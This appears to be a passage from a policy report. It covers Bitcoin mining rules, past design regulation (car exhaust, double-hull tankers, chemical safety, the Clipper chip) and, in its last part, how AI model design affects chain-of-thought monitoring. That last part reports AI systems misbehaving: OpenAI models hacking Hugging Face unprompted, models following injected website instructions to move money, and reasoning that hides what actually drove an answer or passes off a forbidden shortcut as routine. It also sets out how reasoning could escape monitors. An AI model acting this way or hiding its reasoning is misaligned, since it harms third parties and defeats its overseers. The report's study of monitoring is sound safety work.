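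Total emissions are less certain than the 17% rise in carbon per kilowatt-hour. In 2023 Cambridge Judge Business School revised its index of Bitcoin's electricity use because the index had sometimes been too high. The new figure for 2021 was 89 billion kilowatt-hours, which would have produced about 50 million tons of emissions at the August rate of carbon per kilowatt-hour.

The 17% figure also has problems. The map drew on mining pools that represented only 44% of the network, and for August it counted no miners in China, although some were evidently still there. Disguised locations may also have made mining look cleaner than it was. When the researchers removed Germany and Ireland, the average rose to 574 grams. A comparison with August 2020 instead of the whole year would probably have shown a larger increase, because August falls in Sichuan's rainy season, when Chinese miners would have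 been using the most hydropower.

There is fairly good evidence that the ban made mining dirtier in the short run. It is less clear how long this lasted, since miners later found cheap renewable and nuclear power in other countries.

### How New York restricted the fuel

In New York, some owners of old power plants had found that mining could make the plants profitable again. An owner could put mining machines next to the plant and power them without using the public grid. De Vries and colleagues cite environmentalists' warning that miners could bring back 30 fossil-fuel plants in the state.

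The dispute centered on Greenidge Generation, a company with a power plant on Seneca Lake. The plant burned coal until it shut in 2011. New owners converted it to natural gas and reopened it in 2017 to supply the grid, and a few years later they began using much of its power to mine bitcoin. Residents and local wineries objected to the plant's emissions and the warm water it discharged into the lake. The company said it provided jobs and tax revenue in a rural area and complied with its permits.

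In June 2022 New York's legislature passed a two-year moratorium on new air permits for fossil-fuel plants that power proof-of-work mining on site. Existing plants could renew their permits only if they did not increase the electricity they used for mining. The law also required the state's environmental agency to study the effects of mining. Mining companies and the Blockchain Association, a trade group, lobbied against the bill, with support from some labor unions. They argued it would drive jobs and investment to other states and make New York look hostile to the whole industry. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in November 2022, more than five months after it passed and two weeks after she won election.

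The law was narrow. It named proof-of-work, but miners could still use as much electricity from the public grid as before, including at a large site in a former aluminum smelter in the north of the state. It also exempted plants that had applied for permits before it took effect, so it did not cover Greenidge's pending application. At the end of 2021 New York had 9.8% of American mining, or about 3.7% of the world's, and the law closed none of it. It was meant to stop more old plants from reopening for miners, and nobody can say how many would have reopened without it.

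Greenidge faced a more serious threat from New York's general climate law of 2019. In June 2022 the state's environmental agency refused to renew the plant's air permit because the plant's emissions were inconsistent with the state's climate targets. Greenidge appealed and kept mining. In November 2024 a state judge threw out the refusal. The judge accepted that the agency could deny a permit under the climate law, but found it had not properly considered whether the plant's emissions were justified. A year later Greenidge settled with the agency, accepting lower emission limits in return for a new five-year permit.

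The moratorium expired in November 2024, and the legislature did not renew it. In October 2025, State Senator Liz Krueger proposed taxing miners' electricity instead, at a rate that rose with their usage. The tax would apply to the grid-connected miners whom the moratorium did not cover. But miners could avoid it by moving to another state, and Kentucky was already offering them tax breaks.

### How the European Parliament nearly acted against proof-of-work

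The European Union had little mining to ban, but many people there bought and sold cryptocurrency. In 2020 the European Commission proposed the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, known as MiCA, to protect these customers and license the companies that served them. In November 2021, while Parliament was working on the text, Sweden's financial and environmental regulators called for a ban on proof-of-work mining because they worried that miners would take renewable electricity that other industries needed. In January 2022 the vice chair of the EU's securities regulator repeated the call, according to Mayer Brown's *EU Regulation of Crypto-Assets (MiCA)* (2022).

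A draft bill that circulated in the European Parliament in February 2022 would have barred companies, from 2025, from offering or trading coins that used environmentally unsustainable consensus mechanisms. Cryptocurrency supporters protested that this would effectively ban Bitcoin. Stefan Berger, the German Christian Democrat in charge of the bill, postponed a committee vote scheduled for February 28. By March 7 he had removed the wording, according to CoinDesk's *EU Parliament Monetary Committee to Vote on MiCA Next Week* (2022).

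Social Democrats, Greens and the Left revived the idea in a new form a few days before the rescheduled vote. Their amendment would have required a coin's consensus mechanism to meet minimum environmental standards before anyone could offer the coin in the EU, with time to comply for coins already on the market. This was nominally a performance standard, but because proof-of-work depends on heavy computation, a strict enough limit on energy use would have ruled it out. Preiss (2022), in *Crypto regulation passes in Parliament, but amendment addressing environmental concerns is rejected*, explained that coins like bitcoin and ether would have had to change their consensus mechanism or leave the EU market. Ethereum made that change six months later anyway, but Bitcoin was very unlikely to do so.

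On March 14, 2022, the Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs rejected the amendment by 30 votes to 23, with six abstentions (Hetzner, 2022, *A last-minute attempt in Europe to ban Bitcoin fails in key vote*). Conservatives, liberals and nationalists voted against it. If four of them had switched sides, it would have passed the committee, but national governments would still have had to agree to it. The same day, the committee approved the rest of the bill by 31 votes to 4, with 23 abstentions.

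The sponsors mainly argued that Europe could not spare the energy that mining wasted. Russia had invaded Ukraine less than three weeks earlier, energy prices were soaring, and the EU was trying to buy less Russian gas. Eero Heinäluoma, who negotiated the bill for the Social Democrats, said that one Bitcoin transaction had the same carbon footprint as a return flight from London to New York and used 1.5 million times as much energy as a Visa payment. His colleague Jonás Fernández added that Europe should not help rich oligarchs hide their money.

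Bitcoin's electricity use was a real problem, but these arguments had weaknesses. The comparison with Visa divides mining's total energy use by the number of transactions, but miners' spending depends on their reward, so a million fewer payments would save almost no electricity. Most miners were outside the EU, so keeping bitcoin off European exchanges would have saved Europe little gas.

Berger replied that a ban would hurt innovation in Europe and only move the environmental problem elsewhere. "Freedom, innovation and progress were on one side and prohibition on the other," he told Preiss. Other opponents asked why the rule should apply to cryptocurrency when video games and data centers also used a lot of electricity.

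China's experience only partly supports Berger's point about shifting the problem. China restricted the supply of mining but not the reward for it, so miners elsewhere took over. The European amendment would have restricted demand for the coins, which would probably have lowered the price of bitcoin and made mining less profitable everywhere. But Europeans might have bought their coins on foreign exchanges, as many Chinese investors did after 2017, and buyers in other regions might have replaced those who left. The size of the effect is unknown because no large economy has tried this kind of rule.

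Lobbying clearly mattered, though how much is hard to say. Heinäluoma suggested that the center-right had given in to the industry. After the vote, the industry group Blockchain for Europe publicly thanked Parliament, and *MiCA Vote in the European Parliament* (2022), by the French industry association Adan, called the result a victory for cryptocurrency companies. Agence Europe's *Crypto-assets markets, MEPs back down on tough sustainability standards* described the final compromise as less ambitious than the one members had informally agreed on. But many conservatives and liberals also disliked banning a technology, and would probably have opposed the amendment even without lobbying.

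The sponsors also faced the difficulty that no company could decide to make Bitcoin comply, so a rule against its design was in practice a threat to exclude it. AI regulators would not face this difficulty in the same form, because an AI developer can change its own product.

### Disclosure instead of a phase-out

Instead of minimum standards, the committee asked the Commission to propose adding cryptocurrency mining to the EU's "taxonomy" by 2025. The taxonomy lists economic activities and the criteria they must meet to count as environmentally sustainable investments. It can influence where investors put their money but does not prohibit anything.

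The negotiators from Parliament and the national governments then agreed to require disclosure. A draft described in Greenberg Traurig's *MICA Regulation* would have required a proof-of-work coin's prospectus, called a white paper, to include an independent assessment of the coin's likely energy use. The final law, adopted in 2023, covers all consensus mechanisms. A white paper must describe the main harm the coin's mechanism does to the climate and the environment. Exchanges and other service providers must publish similar information on their websites for each coin they offer.

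The Commission's detailed rules require companies to report how much electricity a coin's network uses in a year. If the network uses more than 500,000 kilowatt-hours, they must also report its greenhouse gas emissions and how much of its energy is renewable. Even after the Merge, Ethereum uses about 16 times that amount a year, so the fuller requirement applies to both it and Bitcoin. Customers who compare their figures can see that Bitcoin uses more than 20,000 times as much electricity as Ethereum.

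The disclosure duty began to apply to exchanges at the end of December 2024, although member states could give existing companies until July 2026 to obtain a license. There is little evidence so far that it has changed behavior. Bitcoin's electricity use rose during 2025, but many things affect it, and it might have risen just as much without the duty. There are also reasons to expect a small effect. Bitcoin's energy use was already well known, so most buyers learned nothing new from the disclosures. An exchange embarrassed by the figure it publishes can stop selling bitcoin and lose customers, but it cannot make bitcoin use less electricity.

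The duty does give regulators regular figures in a common format, which they would need if they reconsidered minimum standards. MiCA's negotiators left that possibility open in their provisional agreement of June 2022, where they asked the Commission to report on the environmental impact of cryptocurrencies and on whether to introduce mandatory standards for consensus mechanisms, including proof-of-work.

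### How much electricity mining uses now

Bitcoin mining used electricity at a rate of about 190 terawatt-hours a year in December 2025, up from 138 in June 2024. The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* reports these preliminary figures from a presentation by Alexander Neumueller of the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. Emissions grew more slowly, from about 40 million to 48 million metric tons a year, because miners got 59.4% of their electricity from renewable and nuclear sources, up from 52.4%. Hydropower overtook natural gas as the largest source. Part of the change came from better survey coverage of countries such as Ethiopia, where a new dam has attracted miners.

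If the figure of 48 million tons is right, each kilowatt-hour now releases about 250 grams of carbon dioxide, less than half the 558 grams that de Vries and colleagues calculated for August 2021. Much of that apparent improvement comes from a change in method. The newer figures rely mainly on a Cambridge survey of mining companies, and those that took part represented a little more than half of the global hash rate. Companies with clean electricity may be more willing to answer. Neumueller, Pieters and colleagues calculated 2024 emissions in two ways in the *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report*. They got 39.8 million tons from the survey and 69.6 million from a model based on miners' internet addresses, like the one de Vries and colleagues used. The address-based figure works out to about 500 grams per kilowatt-hour, only a tenth less than in August 2021. Mining has probably become cleaner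 since then, but by an uncertain amount.

Since the start of 2025, several governments have restricted mining or announced plans to, mostly to protect local power supplies. Russia banned mining until 2031 in about ten regions, including parts of the North Caucasus, and later extended the ban to the south of Irkutsk, a Siberian region where cheap hydropower had attracted many miners. Kuwait searched homes for mining machines during a power shortage in the spring of 2025, and its electricity ministry said that consumption in the Al-Wafrah district then fell by more than half. In June 2025 Norway's government announced plans for a temporary ban on new data centers that mine with the most power-intensive methods. Norway's plan distinguishes between consensus mechanisms, but all of these measures apply to mining in a particular place. They can relieve the local grid even if the miners just move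 elsewhere, and that relief is often what the government wants.

Mining has since declined for commercial reasons. The hash rate fell from a peak of more than 1,000 quintillion guesses per second in late 2025 to about 868 quintillion by late July 2026, according to *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026). Bitcoin's price had dropped and many machines no longer covered their costs, so electricity use is probably now below 190 terawatt-hours. Several large mining companies have signed contracts worth billions of dollars to host AI data centers on their sites. In the Cambridge survey, though, only about 10% of miners had already moved any of their power to AI or similar computing, and more than 40% of the rest said they were definitely looking into it. Switching to AI reduces Bitcoin's electricity use but not necessarily the site's, because AI servers also need a lot of power and tolerate interruptions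 less well than mining machines do.

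## When have design rules worked in other industries?

Unlike Bitcoin, most products have a maker that can change the design, and governments have pushed manufacturers toward safer designs for decades. In 1970 the United States set limits on car exhaust that no carmaker could yet meet. In 1990 it required oil tankers to have two hulls. Several governments have required chemical plants to look for safer processes without telling them which to adopt. In 1993 the US government promoted an encryption chip that police could unlock, but almost nobody bought it.

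### Car exhaust

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut the carbon monoxide and unburned fuel in exhaust by 90% by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by 90% a year later. This was a performance standard, so a carmaker could use any design that passed the test. It was also "technology-forcing", meaning it set limits that no existing technology could meet (Equitable Growth, 2016). *Implementing technology-forcing policies* (Gerard and Lave, 2005) uses the law as its case study. Former California regulator Tom Cackette told Hagerty that power plants could clean their smoke with equipment already on the market, but carmakers had to invent theirs.

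Carmakers had little reason to make cleaner cars without a law. In 1970 Phil Myers, the president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, wrote that buyers would not choose to pay more for them, according to Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*. A company that made cleaner cars on its own would have had higher costs than its competitors.

Carmakers mainly objected that they could not meet the deadline, and a Ford executive warned that the law might stop car production altogether. Congress had allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to suspend the limits for one year if carmakers could not meet them. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes the hearings EPA held between 1972 and 1975 to decide whether to do so. The agency found this hard to judge because the companies asking for more time were also the ones that knew most about the technology. A 1969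 antitrust settlement had also forbidden them to share emissions research. Honda weakened the carmakers' case when it met the 1975 limits with an engine that burned fuel more completely.

EPA granted a one-year delay in 1973, but its temporary limits were strict enough that most American cars of the 1975 model year had a catalytic converter. This device passes exhaust over a surface coated with metals such as platinum, where carbon monoxide and unburned fuel react with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water. Lead in gasoline ruins the coating, so from 1974 EPA required unleaded gasoline for cars with converters, according to *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act*.

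After more delays, the original limits on unburned fuel and carbon monoxide took effect with the 1980 and 1981 models. Congress loosened the limit on nitrogen oxides, and carmakers did not have to meet the original figure until the 1990s. Even so, today's cars are 99% cleaner than those of 1970, and the air in Los Angeles had 50 times as much lead in the 1970s as it has now, according to Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026). Part of the improvement came from later, stricter limits and from California's use of its power to set tougher rules than the rest of the country.

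The law worked largely because no carmaker, American or foreign, could sell its cars in the United States without passing the test. The delays gave engineers time to finish the technology, and the temporary limits made companies start using it before it could meet the final limits.

### Oil tankers

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled 11 million gallons of oil. The ship had a single hull, so only one layer of steel separated the oil from the sea. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required new tankers and oil barges in US waters to have double hulls, with a gap of a few feet between an outer and an inner wall. A rock can then tear the outer wall without reaching the oil.

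Owners of existing ships had a long time to comply. Single-hull vessels had to leave the trade between 1995 and 2015, generally starting with the oldest and largest, according to GAO's *Maritime Industry* (2000). Larger ships had to leave by 2010 unless they already had a double bottom or double sides. The final deadline was January 1, 2015, according to *A Final Farewell to Single-Hull Oil Tankers* (Helton, 2014). By then, most tankers calling at US ports had been double-hulled for years.

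Some barge operators feared the cost of double hulls would force them out of business, according to WorkBoat's *Shipper support was key to OPA 90's success*. There was also an engineering objection: the National Research Council compared 17 tanker designs and found none was best in every kind of accident, though the double hull was among the best values for money (Oil & Gas Journal's *NRC* (1991)). International shipping rules later accepted some alternatives that calculations showed performed as well as the double hull, but US law did not, and few owners would order a tanker that could not enter American ports.

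The double hull was not the only cause of the sharp fall in oil spills. Between 1991 and 1995, no tanker or barge spilled more than a million gallons in US waters. A National Academies committee concluded that this improvement could not be credited to the double-hull rule, which had only begun to take effect. The law that required double hulls also exposed shipowners to unlimited liability for spills caused by gross negligence, which gave them a strong reason to be careful. However, the committee calculated that a well-designed double hull would significantly reduce the oil lost when a tanker ran aground or hit another ship (National Academies).

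The barge industry's trade association later reported that spills from its vessels had dropped 99.6% since 1990. That figure also includes the effects of better training and greater caution. Double hulls probably prevented much of the damage, but nobody has measured their contribution separately.

The industry had feared the rule but later praised it. In WorkBoat's *AWO says single hull phaseout was a success*, the association's president said the rule had allowed owners to plan for investments of several billion dollars. Ships wear out after a few decades anyway, so many owners could wait to order a double hull until they needed a new ship. The United States also proposed similar requirements to the International Maritime Organization, which adopted a worldwide phase-out, leaving fewer places where owners could keep using their old ships.

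### Chemical plants

Lawmakers could describe a safe tanker fairly easily, but chemical plants differ too much for one design to suit them all. Some governments have therefore required operators to look for "inherently safer" processes. Operators can do this by storing less of a dangerous chemical, replacing it with a milder one, using it under gentler conditions, or simplifying the equipment. Contra Costa Health's *Inherently Safer Systems Analysis* (2024) ranks these changes first, followed by passive protection such as blast walls and then active devices such as alarms. Procedures such as checklists come last because people forget to follow them.

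Contra Costa County, which has several oil refineries near San Francisco, was the first place in the United States to require plants to carry out such reviews and make changes based on them, according to *Regulating Inherent Safety*. Its ordinance took effect in 1999. Since 2000, an operator that rejects a safer system as impractical has had to document its reasons in detail (Contra Costa Health). The county later proposed that an operator could not call a change financially infeasible just because it raised costs or reduced profits (Contra Costa Health). The California Attorney General concluded that a county could order a plant to use particular equipment or processes.

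The city of Richmond, in the same county, adopted a similar ordinance, but in August 2012 a corroded pipe burst at Chevron's refinery there, and about 15,000 people sought medical treatment after the fire. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found that the county's ordinance did not require a recognized method for judging whether safeguards worked. A more thorough analysis could have shown that the pipe needed a more resistant metal (CSB's *Status Change Summary Contra Costa County (Chevron R06)*). A plant could complete the required review and still miss the danger. The county strengthened the ordinance in June 2014, requiring operators to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable (CSB's *Status Change Summary Contra Costa County (Chevron R07)* (2018)).

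EPA adopted a national version in 2024, which required refineries and chemical manufacturers to analyze safer technologies. The 662 plants that EPA considered riskier also had to assess whether inherently safer designs were practicable, and to adopt at least one physical safeguard or an equivalent set of measures. These included refineries that use hydrofluoric acid to make high-octane gasoline. The acid can kill at 30 parts per million. Some refineries already use alternatives, but converting a unit can cost up to $900 million.

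Industry critics said the rule duplicated workplace-safety regulations and exceeded EPA's authority, according to Williams Mullen. Under a new administration, EPA came to agree with much of the criticism. Its *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements*, published in February 2026, proposed dropping the requirements for existing plants and keeping only an initial analysis for new processes. The change would free about 1,500 existing plants from the analysis, according to E&E News' *EPA targets Biden-era chemical accident prevention regs*.

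EPA's main argument was that it knew of no data suggesting the analyses and safeguards would prevent enough damage to cover their cost. Accidents at the 662 plants had cost an average of $278 million a year between 2014 and 2023. The analyses and safeguards would cost those plants about $209 million a year, so they would have to prevent 75% of the damage to break even. The agency also pointed out that reportable accidents had already fallen from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, and that replacing one chemical with another can introduce new hazards.

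The 75% figure probably understates the rule's value. EPA's accident costs leave out some harms, and a ten-year average is a poor measure of the risk of a disaster that might happen once in 50 years. In 2015, for example, an explosion at a refinery in Torrance, California, threw a large piece of equipment close to a tank of hydrofluoric acid. If it had hit the tank, the average would be much higher. The trend in accidents is also disputed. Chemical releases that injured or killed people rose by nearly 50% in recent years, according to SEJ's *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026). Both figures could be right, since EPA counts only certain accidents at plants in its program.

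No good evidence shows whether these reviews prevent accidents. In 2019 EPA found that places with such rules did not have lower accident rates than the country as a whole. It later decided that New Jersey, which has a similar program, had too few accidents in the relevant industries to support a conclusion, with zero to two a year.

The lack of evidence has made the national requirement easy to reverse. EPA introduced a requirement to analyze safer technology in 2017, removed it in 2019, restored a stronger version in 2024 and proposed removing most of that in 2026. Each version has led to lawsuits, according to Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026). In August 2026, Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) predicted a final rule by the end of the year, but EPA had not issued one by early December. Most plants still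 have until May 2027 to comply with the 2024 version, so they have good reason to delay spending on it.

### The Clipper chip

In the early 1990s, American police and intelligence agencies worried that cheap encryption would soon make wiretaps useless. In April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which would scramble telephone calls but let the government unscramble them. Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* explains how this approach, called key escrow, worked. At the start of each call, the phone sent a copy of that call's key, locked with another key that the government knew. An official with legal permission could unlock the copy and listen.

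The chip was voluntary, but the government hoped to make Clipper phones the standard. It planned to buy them for its own use and make them easier to export than other encryption products. Technical experts, privacy groups and technology companies objected immediately, according to New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars*. They worried about civil liberties, security and lost business. The government also did not adequately explain what would stop corrupt or overzealous officials from misusing the keys (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2005).

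In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that the chip did not even guarantee access for the police. The receiving phone checked the locked copy of the key with a 16-bit code, which has only 65,536 possible values. A caller could have a computer try random copies until one passed the check, which would take less than an hour. The call would still be scrambled, but the police could not use the fake copy to unscramble it.

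AT&T made the only telephone device that used the Clipper chip, according to Exabeam's *Clipper Chip*, and the proposal was dead by 1996 (EFF). *A Milestone in Encryption Control* lists historians' four explanations for its failure: growing public knowledge of encryption, legal challenges, disagreement within the government, and the industry's fear of losing foreign customers. Researchers have not settled how much each mattered. But the feature the government wanted made the chip less attractive to buyers. People who wanted privacy, including the criminals the police wanted to listen to, could use free encryption software instead.

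### Choosing between a design, a result and a management process

These four cases used different kinds of rules, and their success or failure depended partly on whether the rule suited the problem. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002) summarizes a workshop where academic researchers and officials from a dozen agencies discussed when each kind works.

A design standard is attractive when the danger is great and an existing technology is known to work well, as with double hulls on tankers. An inspector can easily see whether a ship has two hulls, and small companies often prefer clear instructions to paying to find their own solution. But a company that has complied has no reason to do better, and the regulator may never check how much the required design improves safety.

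A performance standard lets companies find the cheapest way to reach the goal and adopt better technology when it appears. It works best when inspectors can measure the result directly, as they can with car exhaust. Regulators can't wait for rare disasters such as reactor meltdowns to happen, so they have to rely on computer models of what might go wrong. A company may choose assumptions that make its own plans look safe, which one workshop participant called "legitimate self-delusion".

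Companies can also cheat on measurements. In 2015 investigators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Makers of heavy truck engines had been caught in a similar scandal in the 1990s, according to Nimonik's *The Mirage of Performance Based Regulations*, which draws on a paper by Coglianese and Nash. *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (Coglianese 2017) urges governments to study these problems before choosing a performance standard.

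When requiring a specific design or result wouldn't work, a regulator can require a company to study its own risks, write a plan and follow it. Coglianese and Lazer call this *Management-Based Regulation*, and governments use it for food safety and pollution. It suits chemical plants because each plant has different hazards and major accidents are too rare to measure reliably. But the regulator has to judge the quality of the company's thinking, and the Chevron fire showed that a company can meet the requirements without finding the problem.

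The workshop participants warned that a rule prescribing a technology usually adapts poorly when better technology comes along. Under the American tanker law, for example, a shipbuilder with a safer design than the double hull would need Congress to change the law. International tanker rules address this problem with an equivalency clause, which lets a company use a different design if it can show that the design performs at least as well. Regulators can also combine performance standards with prescribed procedures. American passenger trains have to meet a performance standard for surviving crashes, and railroads have to follow a detailed procedure when inspecting them.

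Several participants in a 2002 workshop thought performance standards were better than design standards in most situations, but they admitted there was little evidence for this. The workshop's advice is better treated as the judgment of experienced people than as a tested theory.

### Four conditions for success

The industrial and cryptocurrency cases suggest four conditions that make it easier to change the designs an industry uses. This list is tentative, because a few well-known cases cannot show which conditions are necessary.

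Design rules are more likely to succeed when a working alternative already exists at a cost the industry can bear. Shipbuilders already knew how to build double hulls, and Ethereum had already tested proof-of-stake before the Merge. Refineries have alternatives to hydrofluoric acid, but the high cost of converting existing units has strengthened resistance. Car exhaust limits are the main exception, since no carmaker could meet them when Congress set them. But inventors had been working on catalytic converters since the 1950s, so engineers had a promising idea to develop. A government may be able to make an industry finish developing an invention if it allows enough time, though this is riskier than requiring something that already works.

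The regulator also needs a property that it can define and measure, such as exhaust in grams per mile or the presence of a second hull. "As safe as reasonably practicable" is much harder to check. EPA could not measure the benefits of safer-technology reviews, which helped its new leadership argue for removing them. But a measurable property is not enough. The Clipper chip and the European Parliament's proposal on proof-of-work both failed, even though anyone could tell whether a phone contained the chip and regulators could have estimated a coin's electricity use.

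A rule is more likely to work if the people who lose from it cannot block it. Ethereum's miners could not stop the Merge, and American carmakers won delays but never got Congress to abandon the exhaust limits. In contrast, every buyer could reject the Clipper chip by choosing another product. Opponents of the European proposal had enough votes to defeat it, and chemical companies have had a new chance to weaken the national rules after each change of administration. The tanker law suggests that a government can also weaken the losers' resistance. Barge owners had up to 25 years to replace their vessels, and their trade association eventually supported the rule.

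Finally, a rule should be hard to escape by moving activity abroad. The United States applied its exhaust limits to every new car sold there and its double-hull rule to foreign as well as American tankers, so a company could not escape either by moving its factory or registering its ships abroad. China banned mining only on its own territory, and much of the activity moved to other countries. Encryption software that competed with Clipper was even harder to contain, because anyone with a computer could easily copy it across a border. An owner cannot easily move a refinery, but this was not enough to make the chemical rules successful.

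## How does a model's design affect whether people can monitor it?

To favor monitorable AI, regulators need a way to tell which designs people can monitor, preferably before a developer pays to train them. How easily people can monitor a language model depends largely on how much of a problem it can work through before it has to write something down. The network's structure partly sets that limit. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which reportedly runs through some of its layers more than once per token and was harder to monitor in tests than the model before it.

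### Why models reason in readable text

Most people can multiply 7 by 8 in their heads but need paper for 4,783 by 9,126. Language models have a similar limit, so Korbak and colleagues describe the chain of thought as a model's working memory.

People might still be unable to understand what a model writes there, because the model could in principle use ordinary words as a private code. Korbak and colleagues think this is unlikely by default. Models first learn by predicting huge amounts of human writing, so they tend to use words the way people do.

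A model may reason in text because the task requires it, or only because it tends to. If a harmful plan is too complicated to work out in a few passes through the network, the model would have to write some of it down even if it were trying to hide the plan. A mere tendency to reason in text could disappear after a change in training, or if the model learned that someone was reading. Korbak and colleagues do not know how much of monitoring's success so far has depended on necessity and how much on tendency. They expect sabotage, or a model copying itself to outside computers, to require extended reasoning because the model would have to plan ahead and avoid detection. But they do not think every dangerous act would require it, especially as people give AI more high-stakes work.

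Besides plans to cheat, monitoring has revealed models writing in their reasoning that they were transferring money because a website had told them to. It has also revealed faulty tests, for example when a model's reasoning showed that it recognized it was being tested.

Developers could lose this advantage without meaning to. With enough reinforcement learning, a model's reasoning might drift away from ordinary English. If developers reward the reasoning itself for looking sensible or inoffensive, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good instead of the reasoning it actually uses. Even training on the final answers can affect the reasoning, because the same parameters produce both. A switch to latent reasoning could do the most damage.

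### How much does reading the reasoning help?

The most systematic evidence comes from OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which introduced 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. In each, one model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did.

In some of the evaluations, researchers change the model's situation, such as by adding a hint to a question, and check whether the monitor can tell that the hint affected the answer. In others, they give the model a problem with only a few valid solutions, such as a proof that requires certain theorems, and ask the monitor which solution the model used. The rest focus on a property of the result that researchers can measure independently, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

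*Monitoring Monitorability* scores a monitor by multiplying the share of real cases it catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and clears 80% of honest work scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every case as cheating scores zero because it clears no honest work.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Models were also easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. Stronger monitors did better, and extra thinking time helped a monitor more if it could read the reasoning. Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had done anything questionable, could provide more information, most of which appeared in the model's reasoning about the question rather than in its reply. In one test, however, monitors could rarely tell from the reasoning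 when a model was adjusting its answer to please the user.

OpenAI also checked whether reinforcement learning was making reasoning less readable. In two large training runs, monitorability rose at first and then changed little. The researchers warned that two runs could not rule out a decline at larger scales.

Their comparison of model sizes is more useful to a regulator. They trained a family of models, varying the computing power used in initial training by up to 100 times. A larger network does more computation per token, so it can leave more of its reasoning out of the text. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a larger model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. Using the smaller model takes more computing time and gives slightly worse results, a trade-off OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". The size of this tax is uncertain because the researchers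 trained each model only once and measured ability only in mathematics, science and coding.

Other organizations can now run many of these tests themselves, because Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets and the scoring code in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*.

### What monitoring contributed in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 several OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills with some of its usual safeguards switched off, and no person directed the attack.

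Reading the models' written reasoning was one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could work out what had happened, according to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank (Kahn, 2026, *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*).

It is less certain that monitoring would have prevented the attack. Hashim (*What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, 2026) reports that many people think OpenAI could have stepped in much sooner if it had monitored the reasoning better. Marcus (*Red Alert*, 2026) notes that OpenAI itself has named better monitoring among the things that might have prevented it. But readable reasoning stops an attack only if a monitor reads it in time and someone can shut the model down. OpenAI has since tried to provide both. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), automated monitors now check all internal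 use of Astra-based models with tools and alert staff who can halt the work.

### What the reasoning leaves out

A chain of thought is never a full record of how a model reached its answer, and sometimes it leaves out something important. In one of OpenAI's health tests, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. In a programming test, Astra tended to describe a forbidden shortcut as routine work, while its predecessor more often wrote that it was getting around a restriction. OpenAI did not think this was necessarily deliberate.

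Omissions like these matter most when a model's actions look innocent. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. A monitor can see a model delete a company's files, but deliberately poor work on a safety experiment may look the same as an honest failure, and only the reasoning could show the difference. OpenAI's tests likewise indicate that a monitor could recognize many highly destructive acts without seeing the reasoning, but not subtler misconduct.

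### Measuring how much a model can do unseen

A model's monitorability can't be tested until the model exists. In 2026 Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind proposed a measure called opaque serial depth, which anyone who knows a model's design can calculate in advance. A model's calculations can be drawn as a diagram, with arrows from each result to the calculations that use it. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through the diagram that does not pass through anything a person could read. Only steps that depend on one another count, so a million calculations done at the same time add just one step.

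The definition depends on what counts as readable. In a more precise version by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, a written token counts if the model originally learned to produce human material at that point, such as text or computer code. The developer also must not have added symbols without a human meaning or modified the model to treat its words as a code for something else. Text still counts after ordinary reinforcement learning, even if the reasoning becomes garbled. Redwood accepted this weakness so that a developer could work out the depth before training.

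For a standard Transformer, Redwood's approximation is:

depth ≈ layers × (4 × log₂ *d* + log₂ *n* + 17)

Here *d* is how many numbers represent each token inside the network, and *n* is how many tokens the model can take into account at once. Both logarithms are rounded up to whole numbers. They appear because each elementary operation in the definition combines only two numbers. To add eight numbers, for example, a computer can add four pairs, then two pairs of sums, then the last two sums, which takes log₂ 8 = 3 steps.

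In an imaginary network with 100 layers, 8,192 numbers per token (2¹³) and room for 131,072 tokens (2¹⁷), each layer adds 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps, so one pass has a depth of 8,600. If the developer runs all the layers twice before writing each token, the depth doubles. If the network instead feeds its internal state back to the first layer 10,000 times without writing anything, the depth is 10,000 times as large.

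| Design | Layers in a row before readable text | Depth by Redwood's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 100 layers, run once per token | 100 | 8,600 |
| The same layers, run twice per token | 200 | 17,200 |
| Internal state fed back for 10,000 steps | 1,000,000 | 86,000,000 |

The ordinary network can also run a million layers in sequence if it writes 10,000 tokens. But a monitor can read a new token after every 100 layers, while the last network in the table produces nothing readable until the end.

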